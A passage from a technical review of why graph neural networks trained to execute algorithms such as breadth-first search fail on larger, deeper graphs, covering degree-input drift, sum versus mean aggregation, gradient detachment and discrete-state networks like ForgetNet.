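Most of the healthy networks, which had passed the chain test, had the same weakness but had learned a higher threshold. Of the six tested, five flooded at an artificial degree between 18 and 23, and one did not flood even at 24.

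### Counting steps or drifting

A network might mark nodes as reached too early because it counts its steps and, after a certain number, marks them all. Alternatively, a node's high degree might shift its hidden state a little further at each step until the readout crosses its threshold.

To tell these apart, the researchers switched the degree input during the run. Every node received a typical degree of 8 for the first 32 steps and its true degree after that. If the network counts steps, the first 32 count like any others, and the flood should begin at step 33 or at its usual step, whichever is later. If the state drifts only under a high degree, those steps contribute nothing, and the flood should begin 32 steps later than usual. Each row of the table is one network, and the numbers are the median steps at which the flood begins.

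| Usual start | Start after the switch | Prediction if drifting | Prediction if counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 35 | 36 | 33 |
| 10 | 38 | 42 | 33 |
| 16 | 40 | 48 | 33 |
| 23 | 50 | 55 | 33 |
| 24.5 | 53 | 56.5 | 33 |
| 42 | 70.5 | 74 | 42 |

In five of the six rows, the result is closer to the prediction for drift. The researchers repeated the test with switches after 2 to 64 steps and classified three networks as drifting, none as counting and three as in between. They got similar results from a second test, in which they took hidden states from a run with typical degrees and used them to start a new run with the true degrees. The older states brought the flood forward by much less than their age in steps.

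The drift also occurs in nodes that no information from the source has reached yet, whose hidden states develop as if the graph had no source. In all six networks, their scores rose towards the threshold when the degree input was high, and rose at most a fifth as much when it was typical. The researchers supplied the correct reached bits at every step of this test, so earlier mistakes cannot have caused the rise.

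Suppose an unreached node's score starts at −6 and rises by 0.5 per step because the node has degree 15. If the threshold is 0, the network marks the node as reached at step 12, even if the source is 70 edges away. No search in the training graphs lasts 12 steps, and hardly any training node has degree 15, so training is unlikely to correct the drift.

This fits the "unexplored states hypothesis" from *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, under which large states are not necessarily the problem. One remedy tested in that paper, starting training sequences from the final states of other sequences, even made a model's states larger at almost every position. Mohsenvand describes a similar drift in depth-first search. As the search goes deeper, the gap between the scores of the correct parent and a wrong one shrinks until the network chooses the wrong one.

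### Clamping the degree

If the degree input causes the flood, fixing it at a value seen in training should prevent it. The researchers replaced every node's degree with 8 at test time and changed nothing else. All 23 networks then solved all 21 test sets perfectly, as did 23 more trained with a method described below. A value of 4 worked equally well.

Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi had not expected this result. Before the experiment, they gave a 50% chance that the clamp would do nothing and a 30% chance that it would repair the networks. The result is strong evidence about the cause because the weights and the graphs were the same with and without the clamp.

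The clamp also repaired errors on graphs that are dense but shallow. On 800-node Erdős–Rényi graphs with an average degree of 15, where the farthest node is about four edges away, the networks predicted the correct parent for 58% of nodes on average without the clamp and 100% with it. A high degree can thus cause errors within a few steps, before a slow drift could build up. The researchers did not check whether the networks marked nodes too early or too late on these graphs.

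### Sums instead of means

The degree is an unnecessary input that is easy to remove, and networks trained without it were perfect on every test set. But a sum over neighbours also grows with the degree, even if the network never receives the degree as an input. To test whether this alone can cause failures, the researchers removed the degree input and replaced both of the processor's means with sums. With ordinary training, 15 of 23 networks then failed on the deep chains, while none of the 23 that used means did.

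A sum can magnify both hidden states and the differences between them. If an error changes every hidden state by at most 0.01, the mean over a node's 18 neighbours changes by at most 0.01, but the sum can change by 0.18. *The Expressive Power of Random-Feature MPNNs Across Graph Sizes* (2026) uses these bounds to show that means keep a network's sensitivity to its starting values independent of graph size. For sums, the bound on this sensitivity grows with the largest degree at every step. *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* gives conditions under which a network trained on small graphs will also work on larger ones. They include a limit to how strongly the output responds to the input, and Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi point out that unnormalised sums can violate such conditions.

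The size of the sum does not explain all the failures. Including networks trained with the other method, 25 of the 46 sum networks failed. Ten flooded, 14 stalled (marked nodes too late or never), and one did both.

The researchers then replaced each sum at test time with five times the mean, since the median node in training has five neighbours. This repaired 17 of the 25 networks. The researchers had predicted at least 20, and nearly all should have been repaired if unfamiliar sums were the whole problem. With seven times the mean, 12 networks still failed, even though multiples that large occur in training, where 5% of nodes have nine or more neighbours.

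Rescaling is an imprecise test because it also removes the normal variation between nodes. When the researchers rescaled only the sum of the reached bits, all 21 healthy networks failed. In a version of the switch test that changed the number of neighbours, four of the 11 flooding networks counted steps, three drifted and four were in between. The researchers cannot explain the stalls.

### Floods that start at a fixed step

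The networks that Minder and colleagues supply with SALSA-CLRS have no degree input, combine messages by taking the maximum, and don't feed their predictions back into the next step. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi therefore expected at most one flooding network in each of the three architectures.

They trained ten networks of each kind with the benchmark's own code and hints, although one RecGNN run did not finish. They considered only networks that timed at least 99% of nodes correctly on 16-node graphs. On the longest chains, three of seven GINs and one of ten PGNs flooded, but none of the eight RecGNNs did.

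Each network began flooding at nearly the same step on every kind of graph. One GIN flooded from step 18 on both chains and mazes, another from about step 39 and a third from about step 94. The PGN flooded from step 28. Nodes in a maze have an average degree of 2, so a high degree cannot be the trigger. One would expect a fixed starting step from a network that counts steps, but the researchers did not examine these networks' hidden states, so the mechanism remains unknown.

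The GIN that floods from step 18 also flooded on the benchmark's own test data, where it marked nodes too early in 199 of 200 Delaunay graphs with 1,600 nodes. None of the other 24 networks marked nodes too early on any of the benchmark's test sets that the researchers examined. Someone who trained only one GIN could easily miss the problem or mistake it for a general property of the architecture.

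When the researchers replaced the maximum in GIN with a sum, all seven networks that fitted the small graphs marked nodes too early, starting at the first or second step. This result agrees with the earlier test, but only four seeds fitted the small graphs with both aggregations, which is too few for a firm comparison.

These networks can mark a node as reached at the right step and still predict the wrong parent, because they predict parents with a separate output layer. All eight RecGNNs predicted almost perfectly when nodes in the longest chains are reached, but on average they predicted the right parent for only 48% of those nodes. Always choosing the lowest-numbered neighbour would be right for 19%.

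### Training changes that prevent floods

The table compares several ways to prevent floods in the GRU network. For each, it shows how many of 23 networks failed on the deep chains and the average percentage of correct parents on dense, shallow 800-node random graphs.

| Change | Failures on deep chains | Correct on 800-node random graphs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 58.1 |
| Clamp the degree at test time | 0 | 100 |
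| Train without the degree | 0 | 100 |
| Add 200 dense, deep graphs | 0 | 100 |
| Add 2,000 dense, shallow graphs | 0 | 100 |
| Add 2,000 sparse, deep grids | 1 | 44.1 |
| Detach the state at every step | 0 | 77.1 |
| Progressive loss | 5 | 61.5 |
| Random starting states | 1 | 53.8 |

Among the changes that keep the degree input, adding dense graphs to the training data worked best. The 200 deep dense graphs are chains of 8 groups, with the farthest node about 11 edges from the start. Chains of only 4 groups worked equally well, though none is deeper than the deepest original training graph, so extra depth was not essential. Adding sparse grids up to 26 edges deep nearly eliminated the floods on chains but did not help on dense random graphs.

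Exposure to high degrees in dense training graphs cannot fully explain why the repaired networks work. The added chains contain degrees only up to about 18, but the networks also worked on random graphs with degrees up to about 37. The extra graphs may have taught the networks to ignore degree altogether, although the researchers did not test this.

Progressive loss and random starting states (see the previous section) both vary the state that training starts from. Progressive loss barely helped, as five networks still flooded. With random starting states, only one network flooded, but accuracy on dense random graphs fell slightly. Neither method adds high-degree nodes to the training data, so neither directly addresses what triggers the flooding.

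### Cutting the gradient between steps

In ordinary training, the gradient passes backwards through the hidden states, so an error at step 6 can also adjust what the network computed at steps 1 to 5. When the hidden state is detached between steps, each step still receives the previous state, but the gradient stops there, so an error at step 6 adjusts only the computation at that step.

None of the 23 detached networks flooded on the chains. When the gradient could pass back through one earlier step, seven of 23 networks failed, about as many as with ordinary training. Detachment also saves memory. On the longest chains, ordinary training needed about 570 MB more for each step and ran out of memory at a length of 32, while detached training used 0.9 GB at every length up to 8,192.

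In *Thinking with Looped Flows*, Suleymanzade, Lee and colleagues (2026) offer a possible reason why detachment could prevent floods. During training, their looped networks receive a noisy version of the solution at each step, with the same noise mixed in at a different proportion each time. A network that stored one version could combine it with the next to cancel the noise and recover the solution without solving the problem. They conjecture that detachment makes such shortcuts harder to learn, because training cannot use errors at the later step to adjust what the earlier step stores.

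But the protection is limited. All three detached networks tested with artificial degrees flooded at values of 18 or more. With sums instead of means, ten of 23 detached networks failed, compared with 15 after ordinary training. This difference could easily be due to chance.

Detachment did not help networks that used a residual update followed by layer normalisation instead of the GRU. All 23 failed on the deep chains with either training method. Some failed even without the degree input, so the degree input cannot explain their floods. Adding 200 dense graphs to the training data still repaired at least 22 of the 23.

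Detachment also suits only some tasks. BFS hints provide the correct result of every step, so the network can learn each step separately. *Learning Length-Extrapolatable Recurrent Models* (Jiang, 2026) compares two tasks. In one, a network repeatedly applies a fixed rule and receives the correct answer each time. Gradients from distant steps contributed little to what it learned. In the other, the network has to store pairs of items and recall them later, so an error in storing an item shows up only at recall. On this task, cutting the gradients between segments of the sequence reduced accuracy from 96.3% to 0.6%.

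### How far the counts can be trusted

The comparison uses only 23 seeds. Both networks succeeded in 17 of the pairs, and in the other six the detached network succeeded and the ordinary one flooded. If the methods were equally good, all six would favour the same method with probability 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 0.031. But the study makes eight main comparisons, which makes it more likely that one looks significant by chance. Holm's correction, a standard adjustment for this problem, raises the value to 0.16, too high to rule out luck.

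Only three of the eight comparisons remain significant after the correction. Two show that sums fail more often than means, one for each training method. The third shows that detached networks do better on dense 800-node random graphs. The researchers chose this set of comparisons after seeing the results, so the correction is less strict than it appears. The data are not enough to rank detachment, progressive loss and random starting states, and each of the last two was tested with only one setting.

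The reset and clamp results don't depend on these comparisons, because they compare each trained network with itself, with and without the intervention. There is therefore much stronger evidence for what causes the GRU network's floods than for how the training methods rank.

The study covers only breadth-first search (BFS). Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi ruled out two of the benchmark's other tasks as unsuitable for testing depth and did not try depth-first search, Dijkstra's algorithm or eccentricity. BFS has yes-or-no results at every step, but Dijkstra's algorithm also has to track distances that grow as it runs, so drift could combine with that growth.

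### Checking input ranges and testing deep, dense graphs

Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi recommend recording the range of every input and aggregate during training and comparing it with the values that larger graphs produce. This would have revealed the degree problem before any test on deep graphs. The check must also show how common each value is, because two of the six networks began to flood at degrees that occur in training, though rarely.

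Such an audit would miss the GINs that flood on mazes, where no node has an unusual degree, and probably also the sum networks that failed with the equivalent of seven neighbours. The researchers therefore also recommend tests on deep graphs, some of them dense, that check at which step the network marks each node as reached.

Earlier tests rarely combined dense graphs with long searches. Mahdavi and colleagues varied the degree only on shallow graphs, and in SALSA-CLRS, searches on the dense Erdős–Rényi graphs end before most floods would begin. The 1,600-node Delaunay graphs are the only test set in which every search lasts beyond step 18, but they are sparse.

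## Networks whose state is kept discrete

Setting the hidden state to zero every four steps repaired five of the six flooding networks in the previous section, because the reached bits already contain everything BFS needs from earlier steps. A more thorough remedy is to let a network carry only such bits, or other values from a short fixed list, from one step to the next. The state then cannot drift, because it can only stay the same or jump to another value on the list.

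### What rounding removes and what it leaves

Suppose a network stores whether a node has been reached (1) or not (0) as a real number, and each step adds an error of at most ε. Without correction, the errors can add up to Kε after K steps. With ε = 0.01, the total can reach 0.5 after 50 steps, which is enough to turn a 0 into a 1 if the readout's threshold is 1/2. If the network instead rounds the number to 0 or 1 after every step, it removes each error before the next step begins, so errors don't accumulate. This works for any ε below 1/2.

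Rounding turns an error above 1/2 into a wrong bit. If the network outputs 0.6 where the right value is 0, rounding produces a 1, and later steps process it like a correct 1. In BFS a reached node stays reached, so the false 1 persists and spreads by one edge per step, as if the node were a second source. Missing a node does less damage, because its neighbour is still marked at the next step and the node can join the search one step late.

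Rounding helps only if errors large enough to cross the rounding threshold are extremely rare or impossible. A search that takes 100 steps on 1,000 nodes makes 100,000 updates. If each update independently has a one in 100,000 chance of such an error, only 37% of searches finish without a mistake.

*Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (Altabaa, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares looped transformers with and without rounding. Each node of a graph held a number from 0 to 22, which the network had to compute from other nodes by addition, subtraction and multiplication modulo 23. Training graphs had at most 32 nodes and test graphs up to 128. Both versions learned from the correct intermediate values. The version with continuous states slowly lost accuracy as the graphs grew, while the version that rounded its states after every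 loop did much better. Altabaa and colleagues attribute the difference to noise that accumulates in continuous states.

Some wrong states evidently remained, because the network improved when the researchers occasionally replaced stored values with wrong ones during training, so that it had to learn to repair them. It then solved nearly all graphs at every size tested. Repair is possible in this task because a node's value can be recomputed from the values it depends on. A BFS network that simply keeps every reached bit cannot correct one that was set by mistake.

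A network may also learn to round its own state. *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages* (2020) tested small recurrent networks on strings about 10,000 times longer than those in training. Networks trained with noise stayed 100% accurate at every length tested. A network can withstand noise only if slightly different states lead to the same result, so training with noise probably had much the same effect as rounding.

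### Discrete states with the numbers kept outside

In *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2025) built a graph network in which every node and edge is in one of a few states. At each step, a node receives a message, a small neural network scores each possible new state, and the node takes the state with the highest score. Edges change state in a similar way.

Each node receives a message only from the neighbour that an attention mechanism scores highest. This is called hard attention. A node with 500 neighbours therefore receives the same kind of message as a node with two, and the softmax flattening described earlier cannot occur.

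Edge weights and distances can take too many values for a short list of states, so the network stores them separately as ordinary numbers (scalars). They affect the discrete part only through comparisons. An ordinary program marks the edge with the smallest or largest scalar, and the attention mechanism can use the mark to choose between neighbours in equivalent states. The discrete part never receives the scalars, so comparing 3 with 4 has the same effect on it as comparing 3,000 with 4,000.

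Algorithms such as Dijkstra's also have to change their numbers. With s_i for the scalar at node i and s_ij for the one on the edge from i to j, the update is

$$s_i' = \text{inc}_i + \text{keep}_i\, s_i + \sum_{j \in N(i)} \text{push}_{ji}\, s_{ji}, \qquad s_{ij}' = \text{inc}_{ij} + \text{keep}_{ij}\, s_{ij} + \text{push}_i\, s_i.$$

Each inc, keep and push is either 0 or 1, and the network chooses it from the discrete state of the node or edge. The network has to learn when to add, but not how, because the sums are computed with ordinary arithmetic. In the five-node example from the first section, b has distance 1 and the edge from b to a has weight 2. If b pushes its distance and the edge keeps its weight, the edge then holds 1 + 2 = 3. If the edge pushes this sum in the next step and a drops its old distance of 4, a holds 3, the correct value.

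### One step of breadth-first search

Yandex Research's summary of the work, *Discrete neural algorithmic reasoning*, lists the node and edge states for BFS. Nodes are either Discovered or NotDiscovered, and edges are either Pointer or NotAPointer. A Pointer edge connects a node to its parent in the search.

After one step on the five-node graph, s, a and b are Discovered, and c and d are not. Node c has two neighbours, a and d. The attention mechanism scores discovered neighbours higher than undiscovered ones, so in the second step c receives its message from a. Because that message comes from a discovered node, c becomes Discovered, and the edge from c to a becomes a Pointer. The only neighbour of d is c, which was still undiscovered when the second step began, so d does not become Discovered until the third step.

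If c also had an edge to b, it would have two discovered neighbours, and only one could be selected. The scalars in this task are the nodes' position numbers, and the mark for the smallest number would select a.

### Training with the correct state at every step

Gradients cannot pass through a hard choice, so training replaces it with a softmax with random noise and gradually lowers the temperature from 3.0 to 0.01. Training runs for 1,000 steps of 32 graphs each and takes less than an hour on one GPU.

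Training uses teacher forcing, which means that the network receives the correct current state at every step and has to produce the next one. Teacher forcing lowered accuracy for Ibarz and colleagues, whose networks had to use their own imperfect predictions at test time. Rounding removes this mismatch when the predicted state is right, because the rounded state is then exactly the one the network would have received in training.

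The training signal covers states, distances and final answers. The network has to learn without direct supervision which neighbour a node should take information from and which operations to apply to the scalars.

### Perfect scores from 16 to 1,600 nodes

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova trained their network on graphs of at most 16 nodes and tested it on all six SALSA-CLRS tasks. In all five training runs, the network was right on every graph at every size. The table compares it with PGN, showing the percentage of correct nodes before the slash and the percentage of fully correct graphs after it. Eccentricity has only one figure because it has one answer per graph.

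| Task | PGN, 16 nodes | PGN, 160 | PGN, 1,600 | Discrete network, all sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFS | 100 / 100 | 99.6 / 66.3 | 98.5 / 0 | 100 / 100 |
| DFS | 82.0 / 19.9 | 26.9 / 0 | 23.1 / 0 | 100 / 100 |
| Dijkstra | 99.3 / 89.5 | 92.0 / 0 | 84.5 / 0 | 100 / 100 |
| Prim | 96.4 / 69.9 | 75.6 / 0 | 66.8 / 0 | 100 / 100 |
| Maximal independent set | 99.8 / 98.6 | 99.4 / 76.2 | 98.9 / 5.2 | 100 / 100 |
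| Eccentricity | 100 | 100 | 83.0 | 100 |

A single network trained on all six tasks also had perfect scores. The networks received the correct number of steps, as is usual on this benchmark.

When its states were not rounded, the same architecture did no better than the baselines on any task, so keeping the numbers separate was not enough by itself. The reverse experiment, rounding everything, would make little sense because it would destroy the edge weights.

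### Checking every case

A network with discrete states can be proved correct on all graphs, which perfect scores on test graphs cannot establish. A node's next state depends only on its current state and one message, and the message depends only on discrete states. In BFS, the receiving node and the sending node each have two possible states, so there are four cases. One can run the network on all four and compare the results with the algorithm's. Edges add a few more cases.

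The attention mechanism needs a separate check because it selects among any number of neighbours. With finitely many states, it can produce only finitely many scores. For BFS, the check has to show that an undiscovered node always gives discovered neighbours higher scores than undiscovered ones, and that the mark for the best scalar raises the score for every pair of states.

If every case matches, the network is correct on graphs of any size by induction, because the starting states are correct and each step turns correct states into correct states. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova confirmed by hand that the transitions of their trained networks match the algorithms.

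This check was impossible for the flooding networks because their next state depended on 128 real-valued entries and on averages over neighbours. For the discrete network, 16-node graphs can contain every case of the BFS rule many times, so matching every hint can be enough.

The check is done after training, so it can't be used to predict whether training will succeed. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova found training robust to changes in its settings, but they don't guarantee that it always finds the right rule.

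### Finite states without hints

Finite states alone do not make a network extrapolate. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova also trained discrete networks on BFS using only the final answers as supervision. They varied the number of states, graph sizes, training length and temperature schedule, but no network reached a perfect score even on validation graphs.

The best networks used their states to number the layers of the search. A network with k node states gave one state to nodes at distance 1, another to nodes at distance 2 and so on. It found most of the correct parents within the first k layers, then ran out of states. With enough states, such a network could be perfect on small graphs, but it would still fail on any graph with more layers than the network has states.

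They suggest fixing this by allowing as few states as possible. A network with two node states and two edge states has too few to number the layers, so a perfect score on sufficiently varied validation graphs would imply that its rule is correct for all sizes. The remaining difficulty is finding such a network without hints.

Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Differentiable Exact Learning*, trained networks with less supervision than hints provide but more than final answers alone. Their networks control an agent that moves around a grid, reading and writing one symbol at a time. The training data include what an expert program reads, writes and does next, but not the program's internal state. A network trained on 25 recorded additions of binary numbers with at most three digits learned to add numbers of 5,000 digits, the longest they tested.

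These networks have continuous states, which the researchers made discrete only after training. In one version, they replaced each set of transition probabilities with its most likely outcome. They proved that the resulting finite machines exactly add, multiply and simulate arbitrary Turing machines. The original networks don't round away small errors between steps, so extending the proofs to them requires assumptions about stability, which experiments support.

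### ForgetNet: dropping the carried history

A network can also discard its hidden state without restricting itself to a finite list. The hints in CLRS contain the whole state of the algorithm, so the current hints determine the next ones, a condition known as the Markov property. Bohde, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Markov Property of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, argue that a hidden state from earlier steps then adds only noise. With x for a node's encoded inputs and hints and h for its hidden state, the usual processor input and the one in their ForgetNet are

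$$z_i^{(t)} = \big[x_i^{(t)},\ h_i^{(t-1)}\big] \qquad \text{and} \qquad z_i^{(t)} = x_i^{(t)}.$$

ForgetNet scored higher than an otherwise identical baseline on 23 of the 30 CLRS algorithms. It did worse on the rest, including Floyd–Warshall, probably because the predicted hints are poor early in training and each step has to learn from a worse input than the one before. A hidden state would let information bypass the bad predictions and give gradients another path.

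The gated version, G-ForgetNet, keeps this route open at first and then closes it:

$$z_i^{(t)} = \big[x_i^{(t)},\ g_i^{(t)} \odot h_i^{(t-1)}\big], \qquad \text{loss} = \text{hint error} + \lambda \sum_i \|g_i^{(t)}\|.$$

The gate g is a learned vector with entries between 0 and 1, and the penalty is lower when the entries are small. On Floyd–Warshall, the magnitude of the hidden states that pass the gate fell to nearly zero during training. The table gives accuracy in percent at 64 nodes, after training on at most 16. The last column shows results for the network of Rodionov and Prokhorenkova, which covers four of these algorithms.

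| Algorithm | Baseline | ForgetNet | G-ForgetNet | Discrete network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFS | 99.5 | 99.3 | 99.96 | 100 |
| Dijkstra | 96.8 | 98.3 | 99.1 | 100 |
| Prim | 92.4 | 94.1 | 95.2 | 100 |
| DFS | 30.3 | 97.1 | 74.3 | 100 |
| Insertion sort | 70.6 | 95.2 | 98.4 | – |
| Floyd–Warshall | 53.0 | 38.1 | 56.3 | – |
| Average of all 30 | 73.2 | 79.0 | 82.9 | – |

G-ForgetNet beat the baseline on all 30 algorithms. Without the penalty on its gate, its average fell to 79.3%. On DFS, accuracy rose as the networks relied less on history, from 30% for the baseline to 48% with an unpenalised gate, 74% with a penalised one and 97% with no hidden state. The gain from dropping history was much smaller when one processor had to learn all 30 algorithms, with ForgetNet scoring 39% on DFS and the baseline 36%.

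ForgetNet removes one place where errors build up, but its predicted hints can still carry errors from one step to the next. In Bellman–Ford, for example, distances are real numbers, and a small error in one becomes part of the next step's input. Unfamiliar inputs can also cause errors within a single step. When Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi removed the carried state from their BFS network, all 23 runs were perfect on the deep chains. With the degree input still in place, however, those runs found only 69% of parents on dense 800-node random graphs.

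### A shortcut in insertion sort

The argument for dropping the hidden state assumes that networks use it for something other than the algorithm. Mylonas and Spyropoulos (*From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, 2026) looked for such use by training the standard CLRS network on insertion sort, which takes the items of a list one at a time and moves each left to its place among the items already sorted. Over 1,000 training steps, the network's error on final answers fell quickly, while its error on hints hardly changed.

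They then applied the layer that reads the final answer to the hidden states of earlier steps, using 64 lists of 16 numbers. After four steps, this gave the fully sorted order for 32 of the lists, whereas insertion sort did not finish any of them before step 14. The test cannot identify the procedure that the network uses, because the layer was not trained to read such early states, but it does show that the hidden states can contain the answer long before the algorithm would produce it.

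The benchmark's design makes a shortcut possible. Its network connects every pair of items, and the answer is a pointer from each item to the one before it in sorted order. A single round of max aggregation could in principle find that preceding item, since it is the largest of the items smaller than the current one. This shortcut may fail on longer lists, where neighbouring values lie closer together. It would also help explain why the two ForgetNets, which have to pass their progress through the hints, did so much better than the baseline on insertion sort.

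Mylonas and Spyropoulos built a discrete network for sorting lists that has little room to learn shortcuts. Each item in the list has edges only to its neighbours, and each position has one of six states that describe its role, such as "the item now moving left". An ordinary program compares neighbouring values and gives the network the result as a bit. From the states and these bits, the network learns when two neighbours should swap and how the roles move along the list. In the list 2, 4, 6, 3, 7, the 3 swaps with the 6 and then with the 4. It does not swap with the 2, so the network has to move on to the 7.

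This last decision needs information that most positions don't have, because the 7 is not next to the 2 and the 3. An extra node therefore gathers information from all edges and sends it to every position. After training on lists of 16 numbers, the network sorted every test list of 16, 64 and 128 numbers. A random list takes about 60 swaps at length 16 and about 4,000 at length 128, so the rule still worked on runs many times longer than those in training.

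The result depended on an additional training signal that indicated to the extra node at each step whether the current item had reached its place. Without this signal, the network did not sort any lists, even at length 16, although it had all the necessary information.

The extra node also limits what anyone can prove about this network. Its input is a softmax-weighted average of the edges, a real number that depends on the length of the list, so checking a finite number of cases does not cover it. The softmax weights may also become more uniform on long lists.

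### The price of discrete states

Building either discrete network requires detailed knowledge of the algorithm. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova take their states from the hints, and they chose the operations on scalars to suit their tasks. Mylonas and Spyropoulos also supply the chain, the comparisons and the signal for the end of each insertion, and they acknowledge that they gain reliability by building in more of the solution. As with Mohsenvand's network, a perfect score on shortest paths does not show that the network learned to add or compare numbers.

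Anyone with this much knowledge could write the program instead of training a network, unless the data are too messy for a hand-written program. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova leave open how well discrete networks would work on such data.

Hard attention also rules out some simple operations, such as averaging all of a node's neighbours in one step, because each node receives a message from only one neighbour at a time. The network therefore cannot follow the hints of some CLRS algorithms at one step per hint. Other CLRS algorithms would need states for the whole graph or operations that combine several scalars. The six tasks with perfect scores are therefore ones that suit the design.

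Tasks with continuous outputs are even harder, because rounding erases real changes as readily as errors. Suppose a network rounds distances to the nearest 0.1 after each step. Adding an edge of weight 0.04 to a distance of 2 gives 2.04, which rounds back to 2, so a route of a hundred such edges adds nothing to the distance when it should add 4. A finer grid delays the problem but needs more states, and any finite list of states has a largest value that a big enough graph will exceed. Keeping exact numbers outside the rounded state avoids this for shortest paths, which require only copying, adding and comparing. It doesn't help when the network must learn the numerical rule itself, as in the simulation of colliding balls, because the learned rule changes the numbers at every step and its errors can accumulate again.
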